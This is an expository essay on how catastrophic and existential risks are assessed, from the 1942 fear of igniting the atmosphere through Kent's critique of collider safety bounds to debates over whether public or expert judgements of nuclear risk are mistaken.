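Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, trace the fear to the physicist Edward Teller, who raised it at a meeting in Berkeley, California, in 1942. The fear was that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might ignite the air around them. Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting, said in an interview reproduced in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become head of the Los Alamos laboratory, went to warn his superior, Compton. Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

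The air can burn in this way only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. Electrons in the hot air give off radiation, which carries energy away through the transparent air around it. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that almost every close collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion. Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature, though the margin became small at temperatures that no bomb of the time could have produced in a large volume of air. Kent notes that they still mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and asked for further work.

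Bethe (1946) added evidence from the stars. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, so if they reacted readily, the stars would have used them up. He called this evidence supplementary because physicists knew the temperature inside a star only from theory. The cosmic-ray limits for colliders have a similar weakness, since physicists also need theory to determine which natural collisions are comparable to those in a collider.

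The figure of three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported a conversation with Compton in 1959. According to her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been higher than that, but calculation put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced the number, since the Los Alamos report contains no probability. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe, who suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Bethe had written in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

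If Buck understood Compton correctly, her article is still evidence of the risk he was prepared to run. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Yet she also quoted him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The two statements conflict, unless he thought three in a million was effectively no risk.

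### From 2 in 100 million to 120 deaths

Kent tried to work out a limit from principles that people already accept. He started with the result that Dar and colleagues had derived from the rate at which stars explode, a chance of less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ that ten years of RHIC would destroy the Earth. His argument has four premises:

1. If a bound is the only reassurance on offer, people should go ahead only if they would do so knowing that the risk was as high as the bound.
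2. Killing many people is at least as bad, per person, as killing one.
3. Gambling with lives is at least as bad as losing, for certain, the average number of lives that the gamble would cost.
4. No government would have allowed RHIC to run if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public.

If the risk were as high as the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the expected number of deaths among 6 billion people would be 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120. That would be at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, so the bound alone can't justify running the machine. Kent thinks that calling a risk negligible requires showing that the expected number of deaths is well below one, which means a probability far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

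Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The risk to each person is tiny, about the same as an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year. But if 6 billion people each ran that risk separately, about 120 would die, and nobody would call it absurd to count them. Anyone who rejects the multiplication has to argue that it is better for the deaths to come all at once in a very rare event. That is a possible view, because the most likely result is then that nobody dies, but it is the opposite of the Dutch rule for nuclear plants, which is stricter about large accidents.

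### Limits of 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²² a year

Kent derived a numerical limit from British rules on burying radioactive waste. Operators had to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people, a group of anywhere from a few to a few hundred, until it was below one in a million a year. He assumed a typical accident would kill about five people, so the rule would allow 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing this by the world population of 6 billion gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year on the probability of an accident that kills everyone.

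The result depends heavily on which rule one starts from. The same division can be done for two other risks that governments have accepted:

| Accepted risk | Expected deaths a year | Equivalent yearly chance of killing 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| British waste rule, as Kent applies it | 0.000005 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| American cancer goal, for a town of 10,000 near a reactor | 0.02 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| European coal plant generating 5 terawatt-hours a year | 120 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

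Spread over ten years, the bound from exploding stars is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. That is 2 million times Kent's limit and about 600 times the limit based on the cancer goal, but a tenth of the limit the coal plant would justify. The waste rule is an unusually strict starting point, partly because it protects a few people from a facility that brings them no particular benefit. Even a critical group of 300 people would raise the limit to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Kent's figure is best read as the limit implied by the most cautious existing policy.

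His second limit also counts the people who would never be born. If 10 billion people were alive at any time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasted the billion years that the Earth has left, there would be 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ future lives. That is 10 million times as many as are alive now, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. The waste rules partly support him, because they give future people at least as much protection as present ones. But they protect people who will exist and might be harmed. Kent's limit also treats never existing as a loss, and he concedes that it is hard to say whose loss it would be. He suggests asking whether it would be far worse if everybody died than if almost everybody did. People who answer no will reject the second limit. The Dutch rule, extended to 6 billion deaths, would set a similar limit, about 3 × 10⁻²³ a year, without counting anybody unborn.

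### The reassurances that Brookhaven's physicists withdrew

In the first version of the Brookhaven report, finished in 1999, Jaffe and colleagues didn't compare their figures with any such limit. They reasoned that if RHIC were going to make one dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should already have made at least 10,000 that survived on the Moon, even on fairly cautious assumptions. Since the Moon is still there, they called this "a comfortable margin of error". But a margin of 10,000 doesn't rule out a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, which would mean 600,000 expected deaths.

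The report also described the limit from exploding stars as "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". That value was the chance per collision at which RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet, on average, in ten years. It was not a safe level, because it meant about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one. Dar and colleagues made the same mistake when they wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound, one disaster would be expected in that time.

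In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at the source of the confusion. If RHIC were certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon's chance of having survived would be about e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival rules out a near-certain disaster, but it is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance. At that risk, cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon, so the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit on the risk is 3 in 10,000.

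When Jaffe and colleagues withdrew these descriptions in response to Kent, they also improved their lunar limits by a factor of ten and said they were not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. Kent thought this response was scientifically adequate. But as far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to approve RHIC again based on the revised case, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.

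### Objections to Kent's argument

Kent himself says that the 120 deaths come from a bound and are not a prediction. He asks only whether the bounds would be enough without the theory of strange matter, and doesn't judge the theory. His argument therefore refutes the claim that the bounds alone showed RHIC was safe, but it doesn't show that Brookhaven was wrong to run the machine.

A more serious complaint is that Kent counts the possible harm and leaves out the benefits. He replies that the comparison with 120 deaths already allows for benefits, since he thinks RHIC would have been refused over that many deaths despite them. That seems right for a physics experiment, but governments license coal plants that kill as many people every year, because people need the electricity. Kent accepts that benefits might justify a looser limit than 10⁻¹⁵, for instance if there were a small chance that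 the physics would one day save many lives. Anyone who counts 10¹⁷ future lives among the possible losses has to count them among the possible gains too. But anyone who argues from benefits admits that there is a risk worth weighing, and Brookhaven had told the public that there was no such risk.

Kent argues that nobody has shown that such strict limits would halt science, and perhaps ordinary life, as some people claim. He adds that further theory and cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk. The limits can sometimes be met, since the cosmic-ray bound on vacuum decay at RHIC was 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for collisions between iron nuclei, far below even his stricter limit, provided that the argument behind it is sound.

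Physicists and officials at CERN and Brookhaven also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and might well wipe out humanity. Allowing for the chance that people would survive, the natural risk is perhaps 10⁻⁹ a year. The bound from exploding stars is twice that figure, so it doesn't clearly pass. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger can't justify adding an avoidable one. The owners of an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die naturally.

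Still, regulators often set limits by comparison with existing risks. The American safety goals allow a reactor to raise its neighbours' existing risk by at most a thousandth. A thousandth of the asteroid risk would be 10⁻¹² a year, which is stricter than the test's supporters proposed but a thousand times looser than Kent's limit.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Whatever limit people choose, somebody has to show that a machine meets it. Ord and colleagues argue that a safety report can't do this just by reaching a small enough number. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. The total risk is then:

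P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that if there is one the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001001, or about one in a million.

Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. Refining the report's calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible gives only P(X|A) = 0, so the formula still applies to Bethe's flat statement about the atmosphere.

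Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a report could lower a moderate estimate of risk, but when the report's figure is one in a billion, almost any figure that applies if the report is wrong will be higher. They also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that people should simply believe the report, the remaining 10 per cent would leave the risk in the example at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

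To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but by one statistical estimate the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Physicists writing a safety report should make fewer errors than hospital staff, but Ord and colleagues doubt that their error rate is many powers of ten lower. The argument about exploding stars takes about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere.

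Physicists at Los Alamos made a mistake of this kind in 1954. They expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out reactions involving lithium-7. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

The literature on the destruction of the Earth contains errors of its own. Until 2015, Kent's paper doubled one of the Brookhaven limits, giving 120,000 expected deaths instead of 60,000. The note correcting this gives a probability of 1 in 36,788, which by its own reasoning should be about 1 in 270,000. Horgan misquotes Compton's three in a million as one in three million.

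### What if the argument fails?

The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is. Bethe would probably have refused to give a number, since he told Kent that the analysis of the atmosphere allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities because the necessary conditions could not plausibly arise.

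Ord and colleagues instead work out how small P(X|not A), the chance of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw in its safety argument. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They consider it overly bold to assume it is that low without a substantial argument.

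That seems too pessimistic for the LHC. Even if the safety argument failed, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind and black holes that neither evaporate nor carry a charge. Their evidence about error rates also covers many mistakes that don't affect a conclusion, such as Kent's factor of two. Counting more kinds of error as flaws makes a flaw more likely, but it makes any given flaw less likely to hide a catastrophe. A fair estimate has to use the same definition of a flaw for both probabilities.

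This reply works for a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, but not for Kent's limits. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is 1 in 10,000, meeting a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ requires P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, to be below 10⁻¹¹. Nobody can judge the effects of an unknown error well enough to support that number, so a single argument can't establish a risk that small, however low the calculated probability.

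Several independent arguments can do better than one. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for combining three about black holes, based on evaporation, electric charge and the survival of white dwarfs. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a billion. But like a reactor's backup generators, the arguments may not fail independently. They share some physics, and if there were a 1 in 100,000 chance that the shared part was wrong in a way that undermined all three, the chance of all three failing would be at least 1 in 100,000.

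### Why our own survival is weak evidence

Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival could be luck. Even if such catastrophes destroyed a typical part of the universe every 10,000 years, anyone alive to consider the question would be living in one of the rare places that had escaped.

We can avoid this problem by looking at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. Astronomers would have noticed, because a collapsed planet would still pull on the others. Some planets around other stars block part of their star's light when they pass in front of it, so they haven't collapsed either. Many stars have survived for more than 10 billion years, even though a star would catch stray strangelets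 or black holes more easily than a planet would.

For vacuum decay, which would leave no such evidence, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay struck each region once in a billion years on average, a region would be 22 times as likely to survive for 6 billion years as for 9.1 billion. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early, and the Earth would be unusually late. They compared the Earth's formation date with a model of when habitable planets formed, and concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters happen less than once in about a billion years.

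Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that a late-forming planet is at a disadvantage only if a disaster can strike before it exists. A strangelet or an asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed. He is right about those dangers, and the revised paper, which acknowledges him for spotting loopholes, relies on planets and stars to rule them out. The argument from the Earth's age still works for vacuum decay, because a region that has already decayed will never form a habitable planet. It allows about a dozen decays in the history of the universe, where the original cosmic-ray argument allowed about one. The vacuum-decay limit for RHIC would therefore be about ten times weaker, which hardly matters for a figure as small as 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

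The overall result is less secure. Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year, which they called reassuringly small. They relied on the Brookhaven report for the claim that nature triggers any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would. Kent answered that the report's most cautious assumptions support a factor of only ten, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰. With 6 billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean 0.6 expected deaths a year. He would not have accepted 10⁻¹² either, as it is a thousand times the risk he considered acceptable. A risk of 10⁻¹² would meet the American cancer goal, but 10⁻¹⁰ would not.

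## When the public and the experts weigh a risk differently, who is mistaken?

Kent judged an unlikely catastrophe by multiplying its probability by the number of people it would kill. Many economists think governments should treat every risk to life in much the same way. On that view, someone who fears a reactor more than a coal plant is mistaken, since coal kills far more people for the same electricity. Other scholars reply that this person may know both death tolls and object to something the tolls leave out.

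### The case that the public is mistaken

The economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk Within Reason*, blamed much of the disagreement on the public's errors. They started from expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. They admitted that people often choose differently, but thought most would accept the theory's rules after some reflection.

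One of those rules is that preferences shouldn't be circular. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) describe a man who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader could give him C, then charge him a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, leaving him with C again and three cents poorer.

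When lives are at stake, Zeckhauser and Viscusi wanted governments to compare policies by their cost per expected life saved. The cost of American regulations then ranged from $200,000 per life saved, for fire protection in aircraft cabins, to $132 million, for a 1979 rule on a synthetic hormone in cattle feed. The money spent to save one person from the hormone could have saved 660 from cabin fires, provided that many more people could be saved at the same cost per life.

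This range came partly from agencies' different rules about cost. Zeckhauser and Viscusi also thought that regulators followed public fears, and that those fears were a poor guide. Few people grasp the difference between a risk of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 10 million, though the first is 100 times as large. People also tend to overestimate a danger after a disaster, and they will pay extra to eliminate a risk entirely.

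Suppose someone must play Russian roulette but can first pay to remove one bullet. Removing it lowers the chance of death by one in six, whether the gun holds one bullet or three. With three, the player might still die and have no use for the money, so a player without heirs should pay at least as much as with one. In experiments, however, people typically offer more when the gun holds only one. Closing a country's reactors has a similar appeal because it rules out a meltdown at home, whereas filters on coal plants only reduce a larger death toll.

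Overly cautious risk estimates can also lead to more deaths. American agencies often regulated a chemical by the top of the range of plausible risks instead of the average. Suppose one chemical certainly kills 10 people a year, while another kills 2 on the best average estimate but might kill 50. A regulator who can ban only one, and goes by the top of each range, will ban the second and save eight fewer lives a year on average. Zeckhauser and Viscusi would rather have decision-makers openly give bad outcomes extra weight than inflate the probabilities.

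The law professor Cass Sunstein reached a similar conclusion in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argued that frightened people think about how terrible an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. He wanted to give more power to expert agencies that were insulated from politics and used cost-benefit analysis.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

The weak point in this argument is the step from expected utility to a count of deaths. Under expected utility theory, people can value whatever they like. Cost-benefit analysis also assumes that each person is the best judge of their own welfare, and measures a safety improvement by what people would pay for it. Replying to Zeckhauser and Viscusi in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) pointed out that this method favours saving the most lives only if people care only about their odds of survival. Someone who would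 pay more to avoid dying in a radiation accident than in an equally likely car crash is acting consistently with the theory.

People seem to care about more than the odds. Slovic and colleagues found that lay people's idea of risk included possible catastrophes, harm to future generations and dread, and called it "much richer" than most technical experts' idea. Yet they reported that people thought accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Someone can therefore get the numbers wrong and still be right that other things matter too.

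Besides the risk of death, fairness and consent are the considerations most likely to matter. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) judges a technology by whether its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society, not just for society as a whole. Economists often approve a project if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if no compensation is paid. Fischhoff thinks the losers have good reason to object. He contrasts a plant worker who chooses to live by the gate, for the cheap house and short commute, with a child next door whose parents couldn't afford to move when the plant arrived. A rule based only on their risk of death would treat the two alike.

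Suppose a government can build a reactor either beside the city that will use its electricity or in a poor valley. The expected toll is 0.03 deaths a year at the city and 0.02 in the valley, where fewer people live, so the valley is the better site if only the number of deaths matters. A valley resident can accept both estimates and still object, because the valley would bear all of the danger and get none of the electricity.

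One answer is to include fairness in the calculation. In *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (2005) defends the method partly because its critics have offered no better way to divide limited money among many dangers. But she would let analysts give more weight to risks that are unfairly distributed. In the example, the city becomes the better site if a death in the valley counts for more than one and a half deaths in the city. She also acknowledges a common criticism of the method, that rich people can pay more to avoid danger. An analysis that values safety by what people would pay can therefore make it look efficient to put dangerous plants near the poor.

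Another answer is to pay the neighbours. Zeckhauser and Viscusi themselves regretted that communities which receive a hazardous plant rarely get compensation. They put the value of preventing a death at several million dollars, based on the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. At $5 million, a resident who bore the 2 in a million yearly cancer risk that the American safety goal allows would need $10 a year. If residents believed the risk estimate and still refused $10, or $1,000, that would be evidence that they cared about something besides their chance of dying.

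Fischhoff's test works poorly when every option harms somebody. A European coal plant that generates 5 terawatt-hours a year kills about 120 people a year. A reactor producing as much would kill about two, at the higher of the two nuclear death rates that include later cancers. The reactor fails the test if one family near the site refuses any payment, but the coal plant fails too, because nobody asked the people who breathe its smoke for their consent. Requiring consent only for the new plant protects the one family and ignores the 120 deaths. Lack of consent is a good reason to compensate the reactor's neighbours or choose another site, but a poor reason to keep burning coal.

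Fischhoff acknowledges that his test can't be absolute. Regulators can't interview everyone a technology affects, so he would have them find out what kinds of trade-offs most people accept. A technology that failed the test could still go ahead if its supporters improved the terms for the people it leaves worse off or showed why it deserved an exception.

Lack of control is a weaker reason to give a risk extra weight. Drivers can make themselves safer by wearing a seat belt and staying sober, whereas a reactor's neighbours can do little to make it safer. But the great majority of drivers believe they are better than average, so much of the comfort they take from being in control is an illusion.

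Concern for future generations also supports both sides. People living thousands of years from now will gain nothing from the electricity that produced today's nuclear waste, but they also won't have consented to the carbon dioxide from coal. Zeckhauser and Viscusi suggested asking what decisions people would make now if their great-grandchildren could pay them to preserve resources and the environment. This includes future people in the economists' method, but someone alive today has to guess what they would pay.

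### Should one large accident count for more than many small ones?

The Dutch limit on nuclear accidents, 10⁻³/N² a year for an accident that kills N people, builds a dislike of large accidents into the law. Multiplying each permitted frequency by the number of deaths shows how strong that dislike is:

| Deaths (N) | Dutch limit | Expected deaths a year at the limit | Limit if every death counted the same |
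|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 100,000 years | 0.0001 | Once in 100,000 years |
| 100 | Once in 10 million years | 0.00001 | Once in 1 million years |
| 1,000 | Once in 1 billion years | 0.000001 | Once in 10 million years |

The rule allows 100 times fewer expected deaths from accidents that kill 1,000 people than from accidents that kill 10. It can therefore reject the safer of two plants. Suppose one plant has an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years, and another has an accident that kills 1,000 once in 100 million years. The first just meets the limit, while the second exceeds it by a factor of ten even though it would kill a tenth as many people on average.

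Three risks that Linnerooth-Buyer compares help to show what people might dislike about large accidents. Each threatens 1,000 people and kills one of them on average:

| Risk | What the 1,000 people face | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Each separately has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying | 63 per cent |
| B | There is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone will face a 1 in 100 chance of dying | 10 per cent |
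| C | There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone will die | 0.1 per cent |

Three risks can cause the same number of deaths on average but distribute them differently. One, roughly like coal smoke, kills a few people at a time. Another, roughly like a reactor accident, has a small chance of killing many at once. A third, roughly like a collider disaster, has a tiny chance of killing vastly more. People who care only about the average should be indifferent between the three. Some may prefer the third, because almost certainly nobody will die. Those who prefer the first may dislike deaths in large numbers, or they may dislike having one event decide the fate of a whole group whose members can do nothing about it.

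Linnerooth-Buyer thinks economists usually regard only the dislike of many deaths at once as rational, although it is harder to defend morally than wanting some say in one's own fate, which critics often call irrational. Disliking many deaths at once seems to make a life worth more if others are lost with it. The Dutch rule depends only on the number of deaths, so it reflects the preference that is harder to defend.

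The rule only sets a limit on each size of accident, and doesn't tell the government how to spend money on safety. Hardly anyone would accept using it to trade lives, because it would treat one accident with 1,000 deaths as being as bad as 10,000 accidents with 10 deaths each, which would kill 100,000 people.

Two better arguments for giving large accidents extra weight are that an accident that killed 1,000 people with high doses would probably also cause many later cancers, and that it would probably empty whole towns. The Dutch line counts neither. Its steep slope may roughly allow for those losses, but a direct limit on released caesium, like Japan's, does so more precisely.

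The other argument is that calculated frequencies seem to be least reliable for the largest accidents. By one estimate, calculations understate the frequency of nuclear accidents costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. If they understated the frequency of 1,000-death accidents by the same factor, and were about right for 10-death accidents, plants at the Dutch limit would have equal expected deaths from both. This supports a stricter limit for large accidents, but it doesn't justify using exactly the square of N.

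Public feeling doesn't support a particular slope either. Slovic and colleagues remark that people have a strong aversion to catastrophes, yet are no more moved by an air crash that kills 500 than by one that kills 300. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group could save 200 for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another group had the same choice described in deaths. Either 400 would die for certain or there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, and 78 per cent chose the gamble. Regulators can't use a preference that changes with the wording to decide how much worse a large accident is.

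So extra weight on large accidents is not necessarily a bias. A government can defend it as a judgement about ruined communities or unreliable calculations, if it says so and keeps the weight proportionate to those reasons. Zeckhauser and Viscusi themselves advised adjusting the weights on bad outcomes openly. The Dutch rule does that, but the size of its weight is a weakness.

### When is distrust of the estimate reasonable?

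Some people accept the economists' arithmetic but doubt the probability used in it. Suppose a woman hears that a large release from the reactor near her house is expected once in a million years. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the figure is right and a 10 per cent chance that the true frequency is once in 1,000 years. Her average estimate is then about once in 10,000 years, 100 times the official frequency. Zeckhauser and Viscusi hold that only the average matters for a one-off decision, so by their rule she should act on her own average.

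Whether her 10 per cent is sensible depends on evidence. Zeckhauser and Viscusi suggested two ways to check whether analysts have underestimated the chance of a meltdown. Analysts could see whether their figures for the components, such as pipe breaks and human errors, had turned out too low, or how accurate similar estimates had been elsewhere. The second check supports her suspicion. Boeing's estimate for its 787 batteries and the NASA managers' estimate for the Space Shuttle were both far too low, and the meltdown frequencies that makers claim for new reactors are far below the existing fleet's record.

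Experiments on judgement also support her. When people give a range that they are 98 per cent sure contains an unknown quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2 per cent of the time, but Slovic and colleagues report that it typically does so 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Experts can do just as badly once they have to go beyond their data. In 1976, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make the clay beneath it fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did.

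An operator's conduct is also evidence about risk. TEPCO kept its calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami from the regulator for nearly three years, and the owner of the Braidwood plant took years to tell the plant's neighbours about tritium leaks. A company that hides bad results may also have left them out of its risk figures, so distrust of the company is a reason to expect a higher risk as well as a complaint about how it treated people.

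But past errors in risk estimates justify extra caution only in proportion to their size. The accident record might lead a sceptic to put the frequency of core damage at today's reactors near 1 in 10,000 a year where an engineer estimates 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't support a figure of 1 in 100. Doubt about the calculations also changes the comparison with coal very little, because the nuclear death toll includes accidents that have happened as well as those engineers predicted.

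Official estimates can also be too high. Early reactor analysts overestimated how often some faults would occur, and Zeckhauser and Viscusi thought that cautious assumptions could overstate a chemical's risk by several powers of ten. People hear much more about the estimates that were too low, because inquiries follow accidents. Someone who answers every figure with "they were wrong before" could reject any technology, including the coal plant or solar farm that would replace the reactor. Distrust is reasonable if the person can say which estimates failed, by roughly how much, and what evidence would restore their confidence.

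Zeckhauser and Viscusi add that an uncertain option can be worth trying because people learn from it. Suppose a doctor treats two patients, one after the other. Treatment A cures half of all patients, while treatment B is equally likely to cure everyone or no one. If the doctor gives both patients A, one is cured on average. If the doctor tries B first and switches to A only if B fails, the average rises to 1.25. Half the time B works and both patients recover. The other half, the first patient isn't cured, but the second has an even chance with A.

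Learning by trial and error works when failures show up quickly and do limited harm. A country that builds one reactor of a new design will soon learn what it costs and how often its valves stick. It won't learn whether the core melts once in 2 million years, because no reactor runs nearly that long. And if a collider destroyed the Earth, nobody would survive to learn from it.

### Should regulators follow public fears?

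Sunstein wanted regulators to respond to people's values but not to their mistakes about facts. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues, 2005), a reply in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the two are hard to separate because people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit their idea of a good society, a tendency it calls *cultural cognition*. An expert who corrects a fear of industry may therefore also be overruling somebody's view of how much power companies should have.

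There are two main objections to Sunstein's account. First, if conflicts over risk came from the public's poor reasoning, the public should disagree with the experts, but on guns or climate change one half of the public disagrees with the other. Second, experts also divide along cultural lines. *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (Kahan 2005) argues that scientists may know more than the public about the size of a risk, but they have "no special competence" to say which vision of society the law should express.

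Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is mostly another kind of poor reasoning. He agreed that officials who neglect people's values are being undemocratic, but wrote that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan and Slovic's rejoinder, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, distinguished whether cultural cognition is a bias from whether the law should respect the beliefs it produces. They weren't sure Sunstein was right that it is a bias, which nobody had yet tested, and they were ambivalent about when the law should respect those beliefs. They conceded that if they had seemed to say a democracy must follow every culturally rooted fear, even one that was factually wrong, they had overstated their case.

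Kahan spent the next decade testing Sunstein's answer. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), his account of the debate, reports that the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most divided over climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. If lazy thinking caused the division, these people should have been the least divided.

In one experiment, people had to work out from a table of numbers whether a skin cream helped a rash, and those with stronger number skills did better. Other participants saw the same kind of table about whether a gun law had reduced crime, and there number skills helped people much more when the right answer suited their politics.

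This evidence is a serious problem for Sunstein's explanation of such disputes but a smaller one for his advice. People can skilfully defend a false belief, and a regulator who acts on a false belief about a reactor will protect people badly. Kahan's findings also don't apply to every risk. On subjects without a cultural dispute, such as food colourings and mobile phone radiation, people who know more science agree more with the experts. Nuclear power in the United States now seems to fall between the disputed and undisputed subjects, since the parties differ far less over it than over wind or solar power.

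Kahan also conceded that some people want laws against drugs or certain kinds of sex less to protect health than to mark other people as deviant, and that a liberal state shouldn't help them. He thought the best defence of Sunstein might be that the dry language of costs and benefits keeps such conflicts over values out of the law. He hoped that public debate could take account of culture without imposing one group's values on another, but described himself as "very uncertain and ambivalent".

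A regulator can often tell whether an objection to nuclear power depends on a mistaken belief about the risk by asking whether the person would still object after accepting the experts' figures. Someone who fears that a reactor will explode like an atomic bomb probably wouldn't. Someone whose valley gets the reactor but none of its electricity probably would, and Sunstein's own principle requires the regulator to take that objection seriously. The test is harder to apply when distrust of big companies has shaped both a person's objection and their beliefs about the facts, because nobody can be sure what that person would want after accepting the figures.

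Shrader-Frechette suggests that groups with different ethical assumptions each do their own cost-benefit analysis of the same project, which she says people have already done successfully in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two groups might then find that they agree on 0.02 deaths a year in the valley and disagree only about how much extra weight to give an unfair death. Voters or their representatives would have to settle that disagreement, since engineers could not settle it by recalculating the risk.
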